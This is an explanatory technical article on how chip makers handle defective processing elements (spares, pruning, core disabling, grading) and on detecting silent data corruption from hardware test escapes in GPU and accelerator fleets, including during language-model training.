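A maker can sell chips of the same design at different speeds. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) notes that NVIDIA sells the H100's die design with either 16,896 (92%) or 14,592 (79%) of its 18,432 small arithmetic units active. The paper attributes the inactive units partly to spares for defects. Random defects alone are unlikely to explain the lower grade, since nearly every die should have enough working cores for the higher one even in the immature process. Power limits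 and demand for cheaper cards are more likely reasons.

Selling dies in separate grades can raise the output. In the mature process, 44% of the hypothetical dies have no defects and could run with all 144 cores. Another 48% have only defects that the maker can work around, and could run with 132. The average output per die is then 0.44 + 0.48 × 0.917 = 0.88 of that of a full 144-core die, slightly more than with spares.

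If customers pay in proportion to speed, G also measures revenue. But they may pay much less for a chip they regard as second-rate. If the 132-core chips sold for 25% less than the perfect ones, revenue would drop to 0.80, and the maker would earn more by selling all its chips as a single 132-core product at 91.7% of the full price. In the immature process, fewer than 2% of dies are perfect, so a top grade would add almost nothing to revenue.

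### When a remedy costs more than it saves

For a small die, discarding can be the best policy. Setting G equal to exp(−AD), the output from discarding, shows that a remedy is worthwhile only if

AD > (ln(1 + a) − ln t) / (1 − (1 + a)(1 − c))

With the inputs used above, spares need an AD of at least 0.055, which means a die larger than 55 mm² in the mature process or 11 mm² in the immature one. For pruning and core disabling, the limit is just under 100 mm² in the mature process and about 19 mm² in the immature one. Assuming the same inputs for each size of die, output in the mature process is:

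| Remedy | 25 mm² die | 100 mm² die | 814 mm² die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Pruning | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| Core disabling | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Spares | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Core disabling does poorly on the smallest die because the maker slows every chip by 8% to save the 2.5% that have defects. The maker could instead slow only the faulty chips.

Splitting a large die also reduces AD. Suppose the maker cuts the 814 mm² die into four chiplets, and each chiplet survives assembly 99% of the time, as *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (2026) assumes. If the maker discards faulty chiplets before assembly, the output is exp(−0.20) × 0.99⁴ = 0.78, compared with 0.44 for the single die. If it disables faulty cores instead, splitting raises the output only from 0.85 to 0.86, before counting the area for links between chiplets. In the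 immature process the rise is larger, from 0.61 to 0.80. Chiplets and core disabling both reduce the output lost to defects, so a maker that already uses one gains less from the other.

### Accuracy as a constraint

Accuracy doesn't fit into G, because higher speed doesn't make up for wrong answers. It works better as a minimum that the customer sets, and the maker then looks for the highest output among the chips that meet it.

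Disabling cores and replacing PEs always pass, because the network's calculations don't change. For pruning, the condition affects only the dies that pruning saves. In the mature process, 43.5% of the enlarged dies have no defects and another 10.1% have defects only in the array. If a share q of this second group meets the target, the output is

G = (0.435 + 0.101q) / 1.0225

This gives 0.52 if all of them pass and 0.51 if nine in ten do. If fewer than about 18% pass, the maker would get more from the wafer by leaving out the bypass and discarding faulty dies. Such a low pass rate is unlikely at realistic fault rates, since most of these dies have only one faulty PE.

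*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (Du, Huang and Zardini, 2026) presents a more general framework. It covers the whole path from training the network to fabricating the chip, with accuracy, area, speed, energy and the number of good chips as requirements. It returns a Pareto front, the set of designs in which no measure can improve without another getting worse. One of these measures is "Confidence", defined as one divided by the probability of success, so a design that meets its requirements 80% of the time scores 1.25, and lower is better. A maker can then see how much the other measures would worsen if it wanted to be 99% sure of meeting an accuracy target.

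### Testing and retraining

Most remedies also need more testing. A maker that discards faulty dies can stop testing a die at the first error, but one that wants a fault map has to find every fault. If the extra tests raised the cost of each wafer by 5%, output per dollar would fall from 0.87 to 0.83 for spares and from 0.52 to 0.50 for pruning. Pruning would give more output per dollar than discarding until the tests added about 18% to the cost of a wafer, and spares would do so until the tests nearly doubled that cost.

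In the mature process, pruning saves about seven dies per wafer, but retraining adds a cost for each one. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the 12 minutes that AlexNet needed would cost $0.40 per chip, one epoch of VGG16 would cost $5, and 25 epochs would cost $125. These costs are small for a large processor that sells for thousands of dollars, but a single epoch of VGG16 would cost as much as the full price of a $5 chip.

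### Counting the chip's lifetime

Spares left over after repairing manufacturing defects can replace parts that fail later. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides a chip's cost by the computing it delivers over its life, measured as the number of transistors in the active cores times the average time to failure.

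In the simulations, each chiplet needed 12 working cores. Each spare module consisted of a core and its router, the circuit that passes data between cores. The chip was cheapest to make with two spare modules per chiplet, but most economical over its lifetime with six.

A simplified calculation shows why the best number rises. Suppose each module fails at a constant rate λ. While k modules work, the average wait for the next failure is 1/(kλ). A chiplet with s spares fails when fewer than 12 modules are left, so its average life is

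(1/λ) · (1/12 + 1/13 + … + 1/(12 + s))

Two spares add only 17% to the number of modules and make this lifetime 2.8 times as long as with none. Six spares add only 50% and make it 5.7 times as long. In practice the gain is smaller, because a broken router can cut off good cores. Adding spare routers as well reduced the lifetime cost from 1.88 to 1.12 in the model's arbitrary units.

This way of counting favours spares because it counts every extra year in full, even though an operator who replaces its processors after five years gains nothing from a chip that would last for twenty. The constant failure rate also ignores wear, which makes old parts fail more often. Liu, Wang and colleagues checked their manufacturing costs against an earlier model based on AMD's data, and the two agreed to within 10%, but they made no such comparison for the lifetime results.

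### What the finished system costs

Silicon is only part of the price of a computer. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) compares complete racks of equipment. The prices for Cerebras are estimates, and the speeds are theoretical peaks in petaFLOPS, or quadrillions of operations per second:

| Rack | Price | Peak speed, 8-bit | Peak speed, 16-bit | 8-bit petaFLOPS per $1 million |
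|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras CS-3 | $5 million | 250 | 250 | 50 |
| NVIDIA H100 | $1.4 million | 64 | 32 | 46 |
| NVIDIA B200 | $1.5 million | 216 | 108 | 144 |

The Cerebras rack delivers more than twice as much 16-bit arithmetic per dollar as the H100 rack but about 30% less than the B200 rack. The paper attributes the Cerebras rack's high price partly to the special packaging, power supply and cooling that a wafer-sized chip needs. Prices also include each company's profit, so they are a poor guide to manufacturing costs. Still, a remedy that saves a few per cent of the silicon can easily lose that advantage if it complicates the rest of the machine.

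### Waste

Making a wafer causes the same emissions whether or not its chips work, so emissions per unit of useful computing are proportional to 1/G. In the mature process, these emissions are 2.3 times those of a defect-free wafer when discarding every faulty 814 mm² die, 1.9 times with pruning, and about 1.2 times with core disabling or spares. In the immature process, they are nearly 60 times as high with discarding and 1.6 times with core disabling. These ratios exclude emissions from packaging and from the electricity the chip uses in service.

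*CarbonClarity* (2025) estimated the emissions from manufacturing AMD's EPYC server processors, allowing for uncertainty about yield. At the 95th percentile of the estimates, manufacturing a chiplet version emitted 29.4 kg of CO₂, compared with 50.67 kg for a single large die.

Ait Alama and colleagues argue that throwing away chips that develop faults in service is wasteful, and sometimes impractical, as on a satellite. Their methods for making a stuck bit harmless need no extra hardware, but in simulations they lengthened running time by 17.8% on average, which would leave a chip with about 85% of its speed. That is worthwhile if the alternative is no chip at all, but an operator with a faulty PE in a large systolic array would usually lose less speed by disabling one column.

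### A safety-critical device

Different customers also need different measures of success. Liu and colleagues evaluated HyCA for safety-critical devices by the share of chips that run at full speed with an unmodified network, and for other uses by how much computing power remains.

By the first measure, retraining and pruning are poor choices for a car's driving computer. So is any remedy that slows some chips, unless the maker certifies the device at the lower speed from the start. If the accelerator is a 100 mm² die made in a mature process, a maker can avoid these complications by discarding faulty dies and lose only a tenth of its chips, an output of 0.90. Spares would raise the output to 0.94 without changing the network, but they make more sense for larger dies or immature processes.

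The overhead of protection in service can exceed the losses from defects. *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (2025) describes a self-test with relatively low overhead, which added 3% to the area of an 8 × 8 array and 0.5% to 2% to running time. RedMulE-FT, the accelerator with paired rows, has a higher overhead. When only its data was protected, 99.36% of simulated transient faults did no harm, compared with 92.92% without protection. Wiese and colleagues report that the fully protected version, which adds 25.2% to the area, runs at half speed in its protected mode.

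If such an accelerator fills a quarter of the 100 mm² die, full protection lowers the output from 0.90 to 0.85, or to 0.42 if the protected mode is always on. Software can switch the mode off, so a car could use it only for calculations that affect steering and braking.

### A cheap edge chip

Small chips for cameras, toys and household devices rarely have defects. At 25 mm² in the mature process, 97.5% of chips have none, and both spares and a bypass take up more area than they save. The maker should discard the faulty chips, or sell them for less demanding products if that takes no extra hardware.

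In the immature process, discarding faulty chips gives 0.88 and adding spares gives 0.94, so a remedy becomes worthwhile. Pruning gives 0.89, but a chip this cheap leaves little money for individual treatment. Even with fault-aware mapping, which is quicker than retraining, tracking a separate weight file for each faulty chip may cost more than the chip is worth. Disabling a column avoids this cost, and many devices are faster than they need to be.

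### A data-centre processor

Discarding faulty chips is not viable for a die of 800 mm², and the operator usually cannot retrain its customers' networks, so the remedy has to work for any network. For a GPU, the natural combination is to disable faulty cores, repair the memory and sell the chips in one or two grades. For a large systolic array, the maker can either include a few spares or accept the loss of a few columns. With spares, all chips run at the same speed, which matters when thousands of them work on one task and have to wait for the slowest.

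Disabling cores gives an output of 0.85 and spares give 0.87, but the inputs are too rough to choose between them on that difference. If spares took up 10% of the die instead of 5%, their output would drop to 0.83. A maker would gain more by raising coverage from 90% to 95%, which adds about 4% to the output of either remedy in the mature process and more than 20% in the immature one. The most valuable work may therefore be on the parts of the chip that papers on faulty PEs leave out, such as the on-chip network, memory controllers, and input and output circuits.

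## Finding defects that the factory tests missed

Every remedy based on a fault map fails for a defect that is not on the map. If nobody knows that a PE is faulty, the chip won't bypass it or replace it with a spare, and fault-aware pruning will leave weights on it. This can cause silent data corruption, which often comes from defects in the silicon and can go unnoticed for long periods, according to Meta (2025).

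Engineers call a defective chip that passes the factory tests a test escape. Even thorough tests let some through. The imaginary 814 mm² die averages 0.81 defects in the mature process. If the tests catch 99.4% of defects, about 5,000 of every million chips sold have an undetected defect, whether the maker discards or repairs the dies with known defects. With the same tests, the immature process would produce about 25,000 per million.

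### Defects that appear after shipping

Some test escapes make errors from the start, because the factory tests never triggered the fault. Others have a weak spot that fails later. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) defines early-life failures as weak chips that pass their tests before deployment but start making errors within weeks or months. Makers run new chips at raised voltage and temperature so that weak ones fail in the factory, but some survive. Wear is a different process that also affects chips that had no defects.

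In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters. A quarter of the faults showed up in tests before deployment, another quarter in the first two months of use, another 10% within six months, and the remaining 40% after about a year. The researchers attribute the later faults to ageing, citing an analysis by the GPU's vendor that heavy use gradually changes the circuits' resistance. Google's engineers don't blame ageing for the failures in their own chips, because most occur long before the end of a chip's expected life.

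The dates don't show whether the defects were there from the start or developed later, because they record when somebody first noticed an error. An original defect that rarely causes errors could easily go unnoticed for a year. Zheng and colleagues report that the error rate usually rises once a GPU has begun to fail, which suggests deterioration, but 40% of 23 GPUs is only about nine, which is a small sample.

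### Google's fleet data

*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates the number of test escapes in Google's data centres. About 5,000 chips per million turn out to be defective over their lifetime, including early-life failures, compared with an industry target of 100 to 500. The estimate is based on chips that vendors replaced, excluding those replaced for other reasons, such as design bugs. The rate was about the same for every type of computing chip.

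Google then ran long tests on some of the replaced chips to see which ones silently corrupted data. From these tests, Mitra and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 chips per million do so. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms, and newer platforms were not clearly better, even though they had gone through more factory testing.

For one widely used server platform, they also published how Google found the defective machines:

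| How Google found them | Defective machines per million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before deployment | 479 | 12% |
| Tests in service | 1,099 | 29% |
| System forensics | 1,886 | 49% |
| Checks in users' software | 393 | 10% |

Each row counts only machines that the methods in the rows above it missed. System forensics means searching crash records for suspicious patterns. One rule flags a processor core if at least 80% of a machine's operating-system crashes happen on that core, with five or more crashes in 30 days and at least three different functions involved. A software bug would tend to cause crashes in the same function on any core. More than 70% of the flagged cores did corrupt data. The shares may well differ for accelerators, which don't run an operating system.

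### Why the estimates are uncertain

Google sends fewer than 10% of its defective chips back to the vendors for a full diagnosis, choosing the ones that look most interesting. The vendors could not reproduce the fault in 36% of the returned chips. Another 29% were early-life failures, 28% had defects that the factory tests did not cover, and 7% had been damaged in transit.

Some of the 36% may have been good chips, because it can be hard to tell which chip in a machine is faulty. But even if a third of all the replaced chips were good, the rate of test escapes would be more than six times the upper end of the target.

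The estimate for silent corruption is more likely too low than too high, because it covers only chips that a test caught. Mitra and colleagues describe tests that seemed complete because they were finding fewer and fewer bad chips, but further tests then found many more. Vavelidou and colleagues set aside 20 Google servers known to be defective, and six passed every test in the study. Computer Architecture Today, a research blog, calls measuring the rate of silent corruption a contradiction in terms.

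### A fleet of 100,000 accelerators

At Google's rates, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would have about 500 test escapes over its lifetime, of which about 100 would corrupt data silently.

To find out how often such chips make errors, Google added checks to thousands of training jobs, covering 1% of their running time. The median defective accelerator produced one wrong output per 1,092 hours of checking. If all 100 corrupting chips were in use and erred at this rate, together they would produce a wrong output about every 11 hours.

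The true figure could be much higher, because the median does not reflect how often the worst chips make errors. If one of the 100 made an error every hour, it would cause more than ten times as many errors as the other 99 together. It would also be the easiest to find, because checks that cover 1% of the running time would catch one of its errors after about 100 hours on average, compared with more than 12 years for a chip at the median.

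*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 faulty GPUs during 35 million GPU-hours of monitored language-model training at ByteDance. Google's rates would predict about 32 wrong outputs in that time. The comparison is rough, but the two figures are reasonably close given that the GPUs had already passed strict tests and the monitoring checked only part of the work.

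### Permanent faults during training

*LLM-PRISM*, a 2026 study by Tyagi and colleagues, tested how one defective chip affects the training of a language model by replaying simulated H100 faults in software. The researchers trained two small GPT-2 models, with 124 million and 355 million weights, on 16 GPUs. In each of the 7,664 runs, one GPU had a permanent fault that corrupted data in a set share of the training steps, from 0.1% to 100%.

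They measured the finished models by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. Repeated runs without faults differed by up to 1%, so they counted only larger differences as changes. For the smaller model, the results in three number formats were:

| Format | Unchanged | Changed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
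| 8-bit floating point (FP8) | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

With FP8, a fault usually either did no harm or crashed the run, which would alert the operator. FP16 runs crashed least often but produced the most damaged models. When a fault was active in every step, the median FP16 model had a normal perplexity of 28.6, but the worst 5% had a perplexity of 192 or more.

These percentages depend on the fault rates that Tyagi and colleagues chose to test, so they are not the odds for a real defective chip. Faults that occurred in 1% of training steps or fewer had no measurable effect on perplexity. If a step takes ten seconds, even the lowest rate tested would cause an error every three hours, about 400 times as often as on Google's median chip. By this measure, the typical test escape would do little harm to training, and the danger would come from the few chips that err often. But the models were very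 small, each run had only one fault, and the replayed faults were mostly single-bit flips, which Tung and colleagues found to be a minority of real corruptions.

Experience with large models is less reassuring. In a ByteDance training job on about 10,000 GPUs, one faulty GPU caused clear spikes in the training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained models on machines that a cloud operator had withdrawn because they corrupted data. Zheng and colleagues cite that work as evidence that a model's weights can drift badly while its loss looks normal.

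### What carries over to inference

In *LLM-PRISM*, errors in the weight updates did little damage, because training averages the updates from all 16 GPUs and smooths them over many steps. Errors in the outputs of layers were much worse, and about 60% of those runs crashed at the same fault rates. This result matters for inference, the everyday use of a trained model, because inference consists entirely of computing layer outputs, and no other GPU's results dilute the error.

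The perplexity figures don't apply to inference, because they measure damage that builds up over thousands of updates. In inference, the weights stay correct and a defective chip affects only the requests it handles. Even so, in *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026), one flipped high-order bit in a running sum changed a medical language model's text for 85% of the questions it answered correctly without the fault. The new text was not necessarily wrong, and the experiment modelled transient faults, but a permanent fault could cause the same kind of error repeatedly.

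### Checksums on matrix products

A checksum test catches errors while the chip does its normal work. It calculates the expected sum of the outputs by a second method, then compares it with their actual sum.

The earlier 2 × 2 array held the weights 1 and 2 in its top row and 3 and 4 in its bottom row, so the rows add up to 3 and 7. For the input (5, 6), the two outputs must therefore add up to 5 × 3 + 6 × 7 = 57. The correct outputs are 23 and 34, which do add up to 57. When the stuck bit turned the weight 3 into 11, the outputs were 71 and 34, which add up to 105. The difference of 48 reveals the fault, even if it is on no fault map and nobody knows the correct outputs.

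Adding up the inputs instead shows which column is at fault. The inputs (5, 6) and (7, 8) add up to (12, 14), so the left column's outputs should total 12 × 1 + 14 × 3 = 54. On the faulty array they total 71 + 95 = 166. The right column's total is 80, which is correct.

The test needs little arithmetic. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 69 billion multiply-accumulate operations, and the test adds about 50 million, or less than 0.1%. The overhead is larger in practice because the chip also has to move the numbers.

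A checksum misses errors that cancel out, such as one output that is 8 too high and another that is 8 too low. It also misses a weight that was already wrong when the chip added up the rows, since both totals then contain the same error. And it covers only the matrix products in a network.

### Rounding errors

With whole numbers, the two totals match exactly. With floating-point numbers, they differ slightly even on a perfect chip, so the test has to ignore small differences. Bfloat16 makes this a serious problem because it can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512. Rounding therefore changes each output in that range by up to 1. Over 4,096 such outputs, these changes typically add up to about 37, which would hide an error of 10 in one of them.

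Lei and colleagues avoid this problem by adding up the outputs inside the GPU, where the running sums still have 32 bits. In their tests, errors had to be about 10,000 times as large for checksums of rounded outputs to detect them equally reliably. But not everyone can use this method, because it requires changing the program that multiplies the matrices. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) notes that most matrix multiplication in training runs in vendors' closed software libraries.

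### Checking attention layers

Language models also rely on attention layers, which combine information from different parts of a text. For each token, the layer computes a score for every other token, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average value vectors. An ordinary checksum can test each matrix product in the layer but not the step that turns scores into weights.

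*Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) uses a single check for the whole attention layer, which compares two totals that should match. For example, if a token gives weights of 0.25 and 0.75 to the value vectors (4, 8) and (2, 6), the output is (2.5, 6.5), which sums to 9. The value vectors sum to 12 and 8, and averaging these sums with the same weights also gives 9. In a simulated attention accelerator, the check increased area by at most 5.3% and energy by less than 1.9%.

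The check reportedly caught 97% to 99% of random bit flips, but by the paper's own equations it should miss any error in the scores. If such an error changes the weights to 0.5 and 0.5, the output becomes (3, 7), which adds up to 10. The check uses the same wrong weights and also gets 10. The injected faults also hit the registers used to compute the scores, so it is unclear how the reported rate can be so high.

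Lei and colleagues have a check that covers the scores, but it works only during training. Training sends error signals backwards through the layer and divides them among the value vectors using the same weights. Since the weights add up to one, the totals before and after this step should be equal. A wrong score usually changes the sum of the weights, which makes the totals differ.

### Doing the same calculation twice

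To save memory, training often discards the outputs of some layers and recomputes them later. Lei and colleagues compare short fingerprints of the original and recomputed outputs, which should be identical. This comparison found 12 of the 18 incidents, partly because it also covers operations other than matrix products. Checksums and related warnings found the other six. Using both methods made training only 0.86% longer, because the system applied the checksums to just a sample of the calculations. Checking all matrix products would have made it up to 2.6% longer.

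The system missed at least one faulty GPU, whose errors occurred in a part of the network that it did not check. Repeating a calculation also can't reveal a fault that gives the same wrong answer both times.

Defects that factory tests miss seem less likely to give the same wrong answer every time. Vavelidou and colleagues made programs on Google's servers execute individual instructions twice, and found 39% more defective servers than the programs' own checks did. In 24% of the errors they logged on a set of closely studied servers, both results were wrong but different. This is partly because factory tests more easily catch a fault that always gives the same wrong answer. Processors and GPUs also rarely execute an instruction twice under exactly the same conditions.

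If a systolic array repeats a calculation with the weights in the same places, a stuck bit in a weight register will cause the same error again. Software could avoid this by swapping two columns before the second run, so that different PEs handle their weights.

### Periodic tests in service

An operator can also repeat factory-style tests throughout a chip's life. Mitra and colleagues favour storing test patterns in flash memory beside the chip. The chip loads them through its scan chains to test one part while the rest keeps working. They cite overheads of 1% in area, 1% in power and 3% in speed. Amazon, Intel and NVIDIA have built similar systems. The operator can add patterns for newly discovered kinds of defect, and can test for much longer than the few minutes per chip possible in a factory. HyCA's scan for new faults, described earlier, applies the same idea within a single array.

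Meta (2022) runs long tests on machines that are out of production and very short ones alongside normal work. According to The Cyber Post, the short tests found 70% of the corruption in Meta's fleet within 15 days, while the long tests took six months but also found cases that the short ones missed. A chip that starts to fail just after a long test could corrupt data for months before the next one. Meta recommends using both kinds of test.

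Both kinds of test miss faults that only particular data or conditions trigger. On one ByteDance GPU, errors in matrix products appeared only when the inputs were in a certain range. The vendor's diagnostic tests, which take hours, detected two of eight machines known to be faulty. Lei and colleagues' checks detected all eight within ten training runs.

When a training job behaves suspiciously, Zheng and colleagues therefore use the job itself as the test. They split the cluster in half, give both halves the same data, and compare the results bit for bit. This slows training by less than 4% and has found 40 defective GPUs, but it starts only after somebody has noticed a problem.

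### Does a tolerant network hide a defective chip?

A defect can go unnoticed if the operator looks only at the network's results. Zheng and colleagues changed 10% of the values in a training run by up to 10%. The loss at first changed by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. Watching the loss and the size of the weight updates would have revealed only a quarter of Zheng and colleagues' defective GPUs. Of the 18 incidents that Lei and colleagues found, 15 caused no visible failure.

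In some of the runs by Tyagi and colleagues, the model scored lower on reading tests even though its perplexity stayed close to normal. Operators quickly replace chips whose faults crash a program, so the defective chips that stay in service longest tend to be those whose errors the network tolerates.

Training a network to tolerate random faults probably makes this worse, because the network will also tolerate the errors of a newly failing PE. The operator can avoid the problem by checking the chip's arithmetic instead of the network's answers. For example, the low-voltage chip proposed by McCourt and colleagues could record every failed remainder check, and a rising count would reveal a new defect long before accuracy fell.

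How makers deal with faulty PEs also affects how easily an operator can check one chip against another. If makers replace faulty PEs with spares, all chips can run the same network and should give the same results. If each chip has its own pruned or retrained network, the results differ even when the tests missed no defect, so the operator needs a separate reference for each chip.

Faults that the maker knowingly leaves in use also cause problems for checksums. In the 128 × 128 array that Sadi and Guin simulated, 819 PEs had non-critical faults, each causing an error of up to 7, so the outputs for one input could be off by a total of 5,733 without any new defect. A checksum test would have to allow differences up to that size, and could miss a new fault that causes smaller errors. Switching off the faulty PEs would allow a much tighter limit.
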